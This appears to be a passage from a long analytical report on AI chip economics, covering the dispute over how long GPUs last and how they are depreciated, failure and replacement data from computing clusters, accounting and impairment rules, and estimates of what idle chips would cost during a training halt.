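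Cooper's defense is that bad estimates eventually come to light. A company that assumes too long a life must later shorten it or take a loss when it retires the equipment, and managers have to explain either one to investors. He cites Amazon's $920 million charge as an example. But this correction is slow, because most of the chips now in service are too new to show whether a six-year life is realistic. By the time they do, companies will have recorded several more years of purchases using the same assumption.

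Cooper also concedes that early depreciation charges may well be too low, though he blames American accounting rules. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, but American rules don't. Suppose a $40,000 installation consists of a $30,000 chip that lasts four years and $10,000 of other equipment that lasts eight. Depreciating them separately would result in charges of $8,750 a year for four years and $1,250 a year for the next four. Depreciating them together over five years, the average life weighted by cost, would result in charges of $8,000 a year. A company using the single schedule would report $750 more profit in each of the first four years, even if it had estimated both lifespans correctly.

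Three years was too short an estimate of the H100's useful life. H100s bought in 2023 turned three in 2026, when their rents were rising and were more than six times their running cost. The same may not be true of the Blackwell chips that companies have bought at 2026 prices, which will turn three in 2029, when there may be no shortage of chips.

### Does the accounting shut out competitors?

A month before Burry's post, Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton CITP, argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that long depreciation periods distort competition as well as profits. He assumed that an AI chip lasts one to three years, a figure that Zeoli traces to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect.

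Kshirsagar's example is Microsoft, which was spending about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that bought computing hardware that actually lasted three years, the hardware would cost about $13 billion a year to replace. But if Microsoft depreciated it over six years, it would report a cost of only about $6.5 billion a year. Kshirsagar argues that Microsoft could use the difference, which he calls a cushion, to supply OpenAI with cheap computing, so that OpenAI could set low prices and win business customers. He estimates that the accounts would take three to six years to reflect the full cost. By then, those customers would have built their systems around OpenAI's models and would find it expensive to leave. Smaller developers without a hyperscaler's backing couldn't match the prices in the meantime.

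But a depreciation schedule provides no cash. Microsoft pays the same $40 billion for the hardware whichever life it chooses, and its managers know what they paid. The cushion works as a subsidy only if the longer life brings in money from someone else, such as shareholders who value the company on its reported profit. Kshirsagar says that better-looking profits attract capital on better terms. That may be true, but the effect is weaker than a $6.5 billion annual subsidy, and it shrinks if investors adjust the figures themselves, as some already do. He reports that Barclays cut its 2025 earnings forecasts for AI firms by up to 10% to allow for more realistic depreciation. A smaller cloud company can also choose a six-year life, as CoreWeave did.

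A hyperscaler can use its large profits from other businesses to sell computing to a partner below cost for a few years and win customers. It could do the same with a three-year depreciation schedule. Kshirsagar worried most about a world in which models stopped improving and customers had little reason to switch. In 2025 he thought the evidence pointed that way, but models have improved a great deal since then.

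### The case against equal yearly charges

Zeoli accepts the six-year life but objects to straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. The hyperscalers generally use this method for servers, but by convention. American accounting rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years.

Zeoli's example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. The owner rents it out for 70% of the year, or 6,132 hours, and pays $0.40 an hour to run it. In the first year, with rents still high from the shortage, the chip earns $32,500 after running costs, which implies an average rent of about $5.70 an hour. It earns $17,800 in the second year and $14,700 in the third, which implies rents of about $3.30 and $2.80. For the remaining three years, he assumes a rent of $2.35,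 the price of a one-year contract in March 2026, which leaves about $12,000 a year.

The sum-of-years-digits method is a common alternative to equal charges. The numbers from one to six add up to 21, so the owner charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21. The table compares the methods, in dollars rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Year | Net cash | Equal charge | Profit | Sum-of-years-digits charge | Profit |
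|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,500 | 6,700 | 25,800 | 11,400 | 21,100 |
| 2 | 17,800 | 6,700 | 11,100 | 9,500 | 8,300 |
| 3 | 14,700 | 6,700 | 8,000 | 7,600 | 7,100 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 6,700 | 5,300 | 5,700 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 6,700 | 5,300 | 3,800 | 8,200 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 6,700 | 5,300 | 1,900 | 10,100 |

The chip earns about $101,000 over six years, half of it in the first two. If its owner depreciates it by the same amount each year, depreciation equals 21% of the cash it earns in the first year and 56% in the last, so annual profit falls by almost 80% between those years.

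Zeoli prefers the sum-of-years-digits method and says it stays within a few points of the cash throughout. That is roughly right if one compares each year's share of the total charge with its share of the total cash. The largest gap is about seven percentage points, compared with more than 15 for equal charges. But rents are flat from the fourth year on while the charge keeps falling, so profit rises from $6,300 to $10,100.

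Owners of other rental equipment do adjust depreciation to market prices. Car rental companies base it on used-car prices and revise it every quarter, Zeoli notes, and Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when the resale value of its electric cars fell. Lenders are also cautious about GPUs and typically want to be repaid within three to five years, before the customer's rental contract ends.

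### How growth flatters profit margins

Equal yearly depreciation charges would do little harm to a company's overall figures if it owned as many old chips as new ones, because overstated profit on the new chips would offset understated profit on the old ones. For example, six of Zeoli's H100s, one in each year of its life, would together bring in $101,000 a year, and their charges would total $40,000, or 40% of that cash.

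If the fleet grows by 50% a year, about 61% of the chips are in their first two years, when they earn the most. Depreciation comes to only 31% of the fleet's cash, or 29% if the fleet grows by 75% a year. If the company used sum-of-years-digits depreciation, the share would be 40% or 41% at any of these growth rates. Zeoli concludes that fast growth adds about ten percentage points to the margin, and that this gain will disappear when growth stops, even if no chip fails and no company changes its estimates.

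Capital spending by the four largest buyers rose by 65% in 2025, and their plans for 2026 implied a further rise of 76%. They also had more than $100 billion tied up in unfinished construction by late 2025, according to National Law Review. Companies do not start depreciating those assets until they put them into service, which is another reason current depreciation charges lag behind spending.

The ten-point difference depends on the 2023 shortage, though. In Zeoli's model, the owner rents out chips at spot prices, and every later generation gets the same extraordinary first year. Contract prices never rose that high. If the owner had instead signed one-year contracts in late 2023, late 2024 and October 2025, at the middle of the price ranges SemiAnalysis found, the chip would have earned about $15,800, $9,800 and $8,000 in its first three years, with the same hours and running costs. If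 it then earned $12,000 a year as before, the first two years would bring in 37% of the total instead of half. Depreciation would take 58% of the cash in a fleet of constant size and 55% in one growing by 50% a year, so growth would make the margin look about three points better instead of ten.

Contract prices rose after their October 2025 low, so a chip bought just before then would have earned more in its second year than in its first. The early peak in Zeoli's example therefore comes from an unusual purchase date as well as from obsolescence, and a front-loaded depreciation schedule would not suit every generation of chips.

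### Where the dispute stood at the end of 2026

No hyperscaler appears to have changed the useful life it assigns to servers since January 2025. Sean's comparison of the latest annual reports, published in October 2026, gives six years for Amazon (five for some equipment), five to 5.5 for Meta, generally six for Alphabet and two to six for Microsoft. Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* for the year to May 2026 describes straight-line depreciation over one to 40 years for all property and equipment and mentions no new change for servers. Oracle reported no significant write-downs of property in that year or the two before it.

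In July 2026, Microsoft extended useful lives only for its data center and office buildings, from 15 years to 25. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the change would have a minimal benefit to operating income in the year to June 2027. It has a larger effect on reported capital spending, because more of Microsoft's future data center leases will count as operating leases, which the company leaves out of that figure.

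The argument has changed little. Burry's estimate was still circulating in November 2026, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a conference on November 18 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft had given a similar reason for its 2022 extension.

Better information about the age of each company's chips would help more than further statements. Rajgopal estimated the makeup of Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider could learn, and he published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it does not rent out computing power, which makes its accounts easier to interpret, and because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. Anyone who knows roughly how many chips a company bought each year can calculate the depreciation charge under a three-year life, a six-year life or anything in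 between. They can also see how many chips are old enough to have tested the company's assumption about how long they last.

Rajgopal wants Meta to give investors a table of its chip fleet that they can audit. The table cannot show what the chips earn inside Meta's business, but it would make the depreciation charge easier to check.

### What a useful life says about an idle chip

The dispute is about when to record a cost that the company has already paid. The recorded charge can differ greatly from what an idle chip would have earned. Suppose Zeoli's H100 stands idle for one month in its fourth year. The owner loses about $1,000 of net cash. The accounts show a $556 charge for that month on a six-year schedule, but no charge on Burry's three-year schedule, because the company has already charged the full $40,000.

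In the chip's first year, however, an idle month costs about $2,700 in lost cash, while the monthly depreciation charge is $556 on the six-year schedule and $1,111 on the three-year one. Using depreciation to price a halt would therefore make idle new chips look more expensive on Burry's shorter schedule than on the six-year one, and idle old chips look free.

The estimate of what idle chips would have earned depends on how long chips stay useful. A one-year halt that begins on delivery takes away a third of a chip's earning life if it can earn for three years after purchase, and a sixth if it can earn for six, though in Zeoli's example the first year brings in 32% of the cash. The evidence from A100s and H100s favors the longer period, so an estimate of lost earnings should include some from chips older than three years.

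A halt could also reduce company profits for a reason that has little to do with lost work. If companies stopped expanding their fleets during the halt, the average chip would get older. With Zeoli's figures, depreciation would rise from 31% of cash toward 40% in a company that only replaced its retired chips, and toward 56% in one that bought none, even if every chip stayed in use. The same would happen whenever growth ended, so a company that blamed the halt for the whole fall in its margin would overstate the halt's cost.

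## Does switching a chip off stop it losing value?

Switching a chip off prevents some wear, but few chips wear out during the years when they earn most of their revenue. While the chip is off, newer chips continue to lower the rent it could earn, and its owner normally keeps recording depreciation as if it were in use.

### Why an interruption is not a replacement

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times during one 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of the stops. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and 58.7% to GPUs in particular.

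A training job can stop for much smaller reasons than a destroyed chip. The chips work in step, so one crashed process can hold up thousands of others until engineers restart the job from its last saved state. Meta would have been losing about 17% of its GPUs a year if each of the 419 interruptions had destroyed a chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates cases where the same GPUs can resume work from those where someone must first reset, repair or replace hardware. A memory error, for instance, may crash the program running on a chip but leave the chip able to run a new copy. The paper cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes fixed 73% of failures.

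Interruptions have also become rarer at Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause of interruptions but now accounts for 7.4% of them, partly because engineers isolate faulty GPUs quickly. Memory faults are now the most common cause, at 22.9%.

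Counts of chips that operators replaced are harder to find. The clearest come from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,821 critical errors on Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days. Staff replaced four of those chips in that time, or about 0.4% a year. They also replaced two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.8% a year, though that rate is based on only two replacements. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), explains why so few errors led to replacements. Staff first let other jobs on the server finish, then reboot it, and they replace a GPU only if the reboot fails.

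Delta's chips are probably under less strain than those in a frontier training cluster would be. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average, and liquid cooling kept them at about 40°C. The counts also exclude the testing period before normal operation, when errors were almost ten times as frequent and staff removed defective hardware.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a much larger fleet, the 27,756 V100s in its Summit supercomputer. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) reported 295 double-bit errors in about two and a half years, on only 112 of the GPUs. A double-bit error is a kind of memory corruption that a chip can detect but not correct. Of the 33 GPUs that had more than one, Oak Ridge took 11 out of service. Chips also fail in other ways, so this isn't a full count of Summit's dead GPUs, but this serious type of error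 seldom ended a chip's working life.

Used chips have held up well too. The cluster of 128 second-hand V100s described in *DumpsterCluster* had 58 incidents in a year of continuous operation, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight required replacing five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Cao and colleagues had stress-tested the chips before installing them and rejected the weak ones, so a buyer who skipped that step should expect more failures.

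The less favorable evidence comes mainly from an older machine, Oak Ridge's Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 GPUs and needed three rounds of rework, one of them on the GPU circuit boards, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites that study for an average of 2.8 years before a GPU failed, and therefore assumes that the world's stock of computing hardware depreciates by 30% a year.

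That rate looks far too high as a measure of wear. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) records failures in 4,220 of the 19,319 Titan GPUs from the older production batch, and none in the other 15,099. The Oak Ridge study covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, which works out to roughly one failure per 24 GPU-years, or about 4% a year. The 2.8-year average seems either to ignore the GPUs that never failed or to treat their removal as a failure.

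IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). This figure covers hardware failures in general, and repaired servers return to use, but it suggests that the low replacement rates at Delta may not hold everywhere.

### Where the "one to three years" claim comes from

The one-to-three-year figure comes from a screenshot that an anonymous investor posted on Twitter as Tech Fund in October 2024. In it, an unnamed architect at Alphabet discussed chips that are busy 60% to 70% of the time and concluded, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most."

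The technology site Tom's Hardware spread the claim. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov wrote that the site could not verify the architect's identity but thought the claim had merit because these chips give off 700 watts or more. A Google spokesperson called the comments inaccurate and said the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards", according to Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, which treated the claim as speculation. Later articles left out most of this caution. For example, BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the figure to explain why data centers use up GPUs so quickly.

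In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Goedecke looked for the interview behind the screenshot. Tech Fund had posted similar screenshots that month and credited some to Tegus, a firm that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke thinks this one probably came from Tegus too. He suspects that experts paid this way have a reason to sound surer than they are, and points out that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would have quoted it instead of guessing.

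Shilov's arithmetic doesn't support the claim either. He projected the 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults from the Llama 3 run to a failure rate of about 9% of the chips per year, or 27% over three years. Even this estimate, which is too pessimistic because it counts every fault as a dead chip, leaves almost three-quarters of the chips working after three years, when the architect expected none to be. Goedecke also cites the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division, who said in February 2026 that the division had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke concedes that Amazon could have been swapping in spare chips, but an executive's public statement is better evidence than an unsourced screenshot.

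### What a year of rest preserves

Use seems to age a chip somewhat. On Summit, GPUs that had worked harder over their lifetimes were more likely to suffer memory corruption later, which Oles and colleagues compare to the mileage on a car. Errors also tended to follow large swings in power over the previous 15 minutes. A chip that is switched off avoids both the accumulated work and the power swings.

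How much switching a chip off helps is uncertain. On the Summit supercomputer, nearly half of the separate memory errors that occurred during jobs were on GPUs the job wasn't using. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), a study of A100-generation chips in three clusters, finds no strong correlation between errors and temperature, power or utilization. On Titan, another supercomputer, reliability did depend heavily on how well the cooling system removed heat.

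Even on generous assumptions, switching a chip off saves much less than the owner loses in rent. A used H100 sold for about $18,500 in March 2026. If a year switched off prevented every failure, the owner would save about $150 per chip at Delta's failure rate of 0.8%, or about $1,700 at Shilov's 9%. Renting out the same chip for 70% of the year at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour would have earned about $14,300 after running costs.

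Shutting chips down carries some risk of its own, because chips and their connections expand as they heat and shrink as they cool, and repeated cycles can loosen contacts. Jon Peddie, a graphics industry analyst, told Network World that switching a chip on and off damages it more than running it steadily. On Delta, servers sometimes stopped detecting GPUs because of loose connections or contacts that had failed after such cycles, but this happened only ten times in 895 days. A year-long halt involves only one shutdown and one restart, so Peddie's warning matters more for an owner who keeps switching a cluster on and off to save power.

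Liquid-cooled racks may need more care. Coolant left standing for months can corrode metal parts and grow bacteria, so an owner would have to drain the system or keep treating and circulating the liquid. Operators have published little about how this affects a rack over a year. After any long shutdown, the owner would also be wise to repeat the kind of tests Delta's staff ran before opening the system to users.

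### Obsolescence carries on in the dark

Switching a chip off doesn't stop it from becoming obsolete, so when it is switched back on, it rents at the current market rate. That rate is usually lower than before, though an H100 left idle from October 2025 to March 2026 would have rented for more afterwards.

Warranties normally run by the calendar too. Chips are usually retired around three years after shipment, in line with warranties, according to *DumpsterCluster*, although the largest cloud companies have kept many chips much longer. A one-year halt would use up a third of a three-year warranty. The owner would then be more likely to have to pay for repairs, or employ people who can do them, if faults appeared at the restart or later.

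Software support also runs out while a chip is off. In August 2025, about eight years after the V100's launch, Nvidia dropped that chip's generation from new versions of CUDA, the toolkit that most AI software uses to run on Nvidia chips. Old versions still work, but new AI software is increasingly built for newer ones.

Old chips can become less useful before support ends, because programmers write for features that the chips lack. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026), which tests Nvidia cards of several ages, notes that hardware support for bfloat16, a compact number format commonly used to train large models, came only after the Turing generation of 2018. A standard technique that uses shorter numbers to speed up training made training take about twice as long on the study's oldest cards, so the experimenters left it off. Owners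 can work around some of these gaps. Cao and colleagues wrote their own software to serve language models on V100s, but that took skilled labor that a large operator might prefer to use on newer chips.

### Trading an early year for a late one

Suppose that wear alone decided how long a chip lasts, contrary to most of the evidence above, and that a chip could work for exactly six years. If it stood idle for its first year, it would work in years two to seven instead of years one to six. The owner would lose the rent from year one and gain the rent from year seven.

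That is a poor exchange when rents are falling. If rents fall by a fraction d every year, the rent in year seven is (1 − d)⁶ times the rent in year one. At 30% a year, that is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. An owner who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would value the year-seven rent at about 7% of the year-one rent, because it arrives six years later.

Running costs make the trade worse. The table starts from the H100's rent of $2.74 an hour and a running cost of $0.40 an hour. The 8% rate is the average yearly decline in H100 contract prices from early 2023 to April 2026, and the 18% rate is the average yearly decline in A100 rents since 2020.

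| Yearly fall in rents | Year-seven rent per hour | Share of year-one rent | Share after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1.66 | 61% | 54% |
| 18% | $0.83 | 30% | 19% |
| 30% | $0.32 | 12% | nothing |

In the last row, the chip would rent for less than it costs to run in year seven, so the owner would leave it off and get nothing back for the idle year. At 8%, the owner would recover about half. The size of the loss therefore depends on a rate that nobody can forecast well, and the owner could gain from the exchange only if rents rose.

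For most chips, though, the owner wouldn't get this exchange. A chip that would have lasted to year seven anyway gains no extra year from sitting idle in year one. At the replacement rates on Delta, at least 95 chips in 100 would still be working after six years of use, so the idle year would add working time to only a few of them.

### Depreciation on a chip that does nothing

Depreciation also continues in the company's accounts. Under the international accounting standard IAS 16, "depreciation does not cease when the asset becomes idle", because an asset can lose its usefulness through obsolescence and "wear and tear while an asset remains idle", as well as through use. Depreciation stops only when the company has charged the full amount, gets rid of the asset or formally classifies it as held for sale.

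American accounting rules have the same result for a different reason. A company may not treat a temporarily idle asset as abandoned, so it keeps depreciating the asset on the existing schedule.

IFRScommunity's *Depreciation and Amortisation of Property, Plant and Equipment and Intangible Assets* also describes the exception for companies that depreciate by use, but that exception matters little here because the hyperscalers generally depreciate by the year. Chips still in their boxes are another exception, because depreciation starts only once an asset is in place and ready to work. If a halt left new chips in a warehouse, their owner would record no depreciation on them, even as newer models overtook them.

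Leaving chips idle for a year doesn't justify adding a year to their useful life. IAS 16 requires companies to review useful lives at least once a year, and to consider obsolescence and changes in demand as well as wear. Switching the chips off may reduce wear, but it doesn't prevent obsolescence or changes in demand. The companies' choice of five or six years is already contentious.

### When a company must write the chips down

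Neither set of rules requires a write-down just because an asset is idle. American companies test for impairment when events suggest that they may not recover an asset's book value. The rules list examples, including a large fall in the asset's market price, a significant adverse change in how it is used, an adverse action by a regulator, and an expectation that the company will probably dispose of it well before the end of its useful life. A government order to stop training for a year would probably trigger a test for more than one of these reasons, but a developer's own two-month pause might not trigger one.

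The American test compares book value with the undiscounted cash the company still expects from the asset. If the cash falls short, the company writes the asset down to fair value, which is roughly what a buyer would pay and does account for how long the cash will take to arrive. The company can't reverse the write-down, even if the halt ends early.

Under international rules, when an asset shows signs of impairment, a company compares its book value with either the discounted value of its future cash flows or what a sale would bring in after costs, whichever is higher. Because there is no undiscounted step, companies tend to record losses sooner, but they must reverse them if the asset's prospects recover.

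Under both sets of rules, a company tests the smallest group of assets whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest, and that group may include several clusters. A developer with one large training cluster might have to test it on its own. A hyperscaler that moves work freely among its data centers could test the idle cluster together with busy ones, whose earnings might hide the loss. All of this applies to installed chips, not unsold stock such as the H20s that Nvidia wrote down in 2025.

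### A $10 billion cluster halted for a year

Consider a company that buys 250,000 H100s for $10 billion, or $40,000 each including their share of the servers. It spreads the cost equally over six years and assumes the chips will then have no resale value. After one year of work, their book value is $8.3 billion. A one-year halt then begins.

If the chips had been rented out 70% of the time at the October 2026 rent, the cluster would have brought in about $3.6 billion after running costs during the halted year. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what the American accounts would record if the company expected rents to fall afterward by 30% a year or by 8%. The running cost stays at $0.40 per chip per hour, and the discount rate is 10%. The figures are based on the company testing the cluster on its own at the start of the halt, and they leave out the cost of keeping the idle building.

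| | Rents falling 30% a year | Rents falling 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cash lost during the halt | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Book value at the start of the halt | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Undiscounted cash expected after the halt | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Write-down | 4.5 | none |
| Depreciation during the halt | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The halt costs the company $3.6 billion of cash in both columns, but it records an expense of $5.3 billion in one and $1.7 billion in the other. A two-year halt would lead to a write-down even if rents fell by 8%, because the company would expect only about $8.0 billion of cash afterward.

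If rents fall by 30%, the cluster fails the test because its remaining cash, $5.0 billion before discounting, is less than its book value of $8.3 billion. The company writes the cluster down to the discounted value of that cash, about $3.8 billion. Most of the write-down, about $3.3 billion, is the missing year's cash discounted by one year, so adding the write-down to the $3.6 billion would count the same loss twice.

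The rest of the write-down is a shortfall that existed before the halt but that the company recorded only because of it. Even with no halt, the cluster's future cash was worth only $7.1 billion after discounting, less than its book value. Before the halt, the company had no reason to record the difference, because the undiscounted total of $8.6 billion narrowly passed the test.

The write-down also makes later profits look better. The company spreads the remaining $3.8 billion over five years, so it charges about $0.8 billion a year in depreciation instead of $1.7 billion. When the cluster restarts, reported profit is $0.9 billion a year higher than without the write-down, although the chips earn the same cash.

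## How much does an idle fleet lose in a month?

An H100 left idle for a month costs its owner about $1,350 in lost rent at October 2026 prices. A one-gigawatt site full of current chips would lose between $0.8 billion and $3.3 billion a month. These figures and all the calculations below are illustrations that use round inputs and assume the idle chips can do no other permitted work.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what an AI pause would cost in idle hardware. The closest published calculation concerns construction delays. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared ways of powering new AI data centers in the United States, where the wait for a grid connection exceeds five years in some regions. They counted both the cost of electricity and the value of the computing lost while a site waits for power, which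 depends on the length of the delay and the price of a chip-hour. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network were rarely the cheapest source of electricity, but they are quick to build. When the value of lost computing was included, they became the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could be ready sooner.

A company that expects a construction delay can put off buying chips, whereas a training halt idles chips it has already paid for. In both cases, the loss can be calculated by multiplying the lost chip-hours by a price, but the right price is hard to choose.

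### From a chip's price to its monthly rent

A chip's value is the sum of the net rents it can still earn, discounted for the wait. The sum becomes simple if the rent falls at a constant rate. Let R be the chip's net rent per year today, d the rate at which that rent falls, and r the yearly return the owner could get on the money elsewhere. After t years the chip earns R·e^(−dt) a year, and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) dollars now. Adding up all the future rents gives

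V = ∫₀^∞ R·e^(−(r+d)t) dt = R/(r + d)

The two rates add together because both reduce what a future month of rent is worth today. The rent itself is lower by then, and the owner has to wait for it. Rearranging gives R = V(r + d), so a month of idleness costs about

V(r + d)/12

Suppose a chip is worth $20,000, r is 10% and d is 30%. The chip must then earn $8,000 a year, or $667 a month. Of that, $500 covers the chip's loss of value and $167 is the return on the money tied up in it. A chip that loses value faster has to earn back its price sooner, so if d were 50%, an idle month would cost $1,000.

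The continuous rate d equals −ln(1 − yearly fall), which is a little higher than the yearly fall itself. The 28% yearly fall in H100 on-demand prices since 2023 becomes 0.33, the 18% fall in A100 rents becomes 0.20, and the 8% fall in H100 contract prices becomes 0.08. With r at 10%, an idle month for a $20,000 chip costs about $710, $500 and $310 at those respective rates. For trained models, Zhang and colleagues find a continuous rate of about 3.2 a year, nearly ten times the highest chip rate.

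A constant d is a simplification, since H100 rents fell steeply at first and then rose in 2026.

The formula also lets the chip earn rent forever. If it has only T years left, the rent has to be higher to justify the same price:

R = V(r + d)/(1 − e^(−(r+d)T))

With six years left, the correction adds 10%. With three years left, the $20,000 chip has to earn about $950 a month instead of $667.

### One H100 for one month

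A month has about 730 hours. If the owner would have rented the chip out for 70% of them, a month-long halt means 511 hours of lost rent. EconoTimes put the price of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October.

Switching the chip off saves some electricity. Newkirk and colleagues put the average draw of a server with eight H100s at 7.3 kilowatts during training, or 0.91 kilowatts per chip. In its cost model of a large US data center, Epoch AI adds 14% for cooling and other overheads and assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At these figures, a chip uses about $0.09 of electricity per hour. The estimate would be $0.15 using the server's maximum rated power and a price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

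Philpot reports that used servers with eight H100s traded at $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, or about $19,000 to $22,500 per chip. The calculation below uses a market value of $20,000 per chip, with r + d at 0.4. The book charge starts from a purchase price of $40,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server, network and storage.

| Method | Calculation | One idle month |
|---|---|---|
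| Lost rent | 511 × ($2.74 − $0.09) | $1,350 |
| Market value | $20,000 × 0.4 ÷ 12 | $670 |
| Book charge over six years | $40,000 ÷ 72 | $556 |
| Book charge over three years | $40,000 ÷ 36 | $1,111 |

The book charge would be the same if H100 rents doubled tomorrow, so it can't show what an idle month costs.

The lost rent is twice as high as the market value, though the two should agree because a chip's price is supposed to reflect the rent it will earn. They would match if r + d were about 0.81, which would mean rents halving every year. H100 on-demand prices halved between mid-2023 and mid-2024 but have not fallen that fast since.

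Much of the gap probably comes from the chip's age and the other costs that rent covers. An H100 from 2023 may have only about three years left, which raises the market-value figure to $950. About $190 of the monthly rent pays for space and cooling, if those cost $150 per kilowatt in someone else's data center. That leaves $1,160, about $210 more than the market-value figure. The $210 has to cover the network outside the server, staff and finding customers, none of which come with a used server. Rents have also risen since early 2026, when Philpot collected his prices.

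Lost rent is still the better measure for an owner with a working cluster, who may not be free to sell the chips when a halt begins. According to Cape Fear Advisors, loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out computing power, forbid ordinary sales of GPU servers.

Even the estimate of lost rent is accurate only to within a few hundred dollars. At the advertised median of $3.53 an hour, the loss would be about $1,760. An owner with a one-year contract at $2.40, the middle of the range in April 2026, would have been paid for all 730 hours and would lose about $1,690 after saving on power. The assumption that an on-demand chip is busy 70% of the time therefore affects the estimate about as much as the choice between two published prices.

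### Counting one loss twice

Adding an idle chip's fall in value to its lost rent overstates the loss from idling, because a working chip loses value too. For the $20,000 chip, adding the $500 fall to the $667 of rent would give $1,167, which is 75% too high.

Adding all three figures together would be worse, because the lost rent, the market-value figure and the six-year book charge total almost $2,600 for the H100, nearly twice what the owner loses.

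Adding the owner's other bills to the $1,350 would also count them twice. That figure is the rent the chip would have earned less only the electricity saved, so it already includes the money that would have covered the $190 a month the owner still pays for the idle chip's space. The same applies to interest on a loan used to buy the chips.

An estimate can also count the same idle hours twice. If a developer keeps paying rent on a cluster during a halt, the developer bears the loss and the cloud company still receives its rent. Adding the cloud company's "lost" rent to the developer's wasted payments would double the total.

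The halt also creates some costs that add to the lost rent, such as treating the coolant in racks left idle for months and testing the chips before a restart.

### What switching the chips off saves

Switching off an H100 saves $0.09 an hour in electricity, about 3% of its rent. Leaving it on but idle saves even less, since it still draws some power.

An owner who could also stop paying for the space would save another $0.26 an hour, but few could do so for a short halt. Utilities charge large customers for capacity as well as for each kilowatt-hour, as Newkirk and colleagues explain, and switching off the chips cuts only the second charge. The owner could avoid the capacity charge by giving up the grid connection, but getting a new one takes several years, so this would be a poor choice unless the owner expected the halt to last about that long. A site with its own solar panels and batteries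 would save almost nothing by switching off the chips, because it has already paid for its power supply.

The savings are similarly small at a large site. Epoch AI models a data center with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment, running at 71% of capacity on average. With Epoch's assumed electricity price and overheads, the site would use about $590 million of electricity a year, or $49 million a month. Epoch estimates the site's full yearly cost at $8.5 billion, including buildings and hardware spread over their lives, so electricity is about 7% of the total.

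Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and Amelia Michael estimate that such a site's operating expenses total $0.9 billion a year. Even if the owner could also stop paying technicians, taxes and maintenance bills, about nine-tenths of the cost would remain.

### 100,000 chips and a one-gigawatt site

H100s are now two generations behind the newest Nvidia chips in wide use, counting the Blackwell Ultra chips in GB300 racks as a separate generation. According to SemiAnalysis, a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 H100s, so a one-gigawatt cluster would hold about 480,000. A gigawatt is enormous for a single site, but Microsoft said it added about that much capacity across its data centers in the second quarter of 2026.

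Large customers usually pay for a block of capacity, so prices per megawatt are a better guide than posted hourly rates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected such prices from company disclosures and found that customers who commit for longer pay much less:

- Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million per megawatt per year under a five-year contract. Other contracts of five years or more pay up to $18.7 million.
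- IREN's recent three-year contracts pay more than $20 million.
- CoreWeave charged about $40 million for contracts of three to six months signed in the third quarter of 2026.

The table uses $9.7 million, $20 million and $40 million as its low, middle and high cases. It assumes the customer would have paid for every hour and subtracts the electricity saved.

| Case | Yearly price per megawatt | Price per chip-hour | Monthly loss, 100,000 chips | Monthly loss, one gigawatt |
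|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $9.7 million | $2.31 | $160 million | $0.8 billion |
| Middle | $20 million | $4.76 | $340 million | $1.6 billion |
| High | $40 million | $9.51 | $680 million | $3.3 billion |

In the middle case, an idle gigawatt loses about $54 million a day. Over a month, the loss equals about 12% of Microsoft's average monthly spending on capital equipment in the quarter when it invested $41 billion.

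The three-year price seems the most reasonable single choice. The low price comes from a contract with an unusually creditworthy customer, and an owner looking for a tenant in late 2026 could get more. The high price is what customers pay for the limited capacity that providers have free at short notice. It covers only the next few months, which fits a short halt, but an owner who offered an entire gigawatt on those terms would probably have to accept less.

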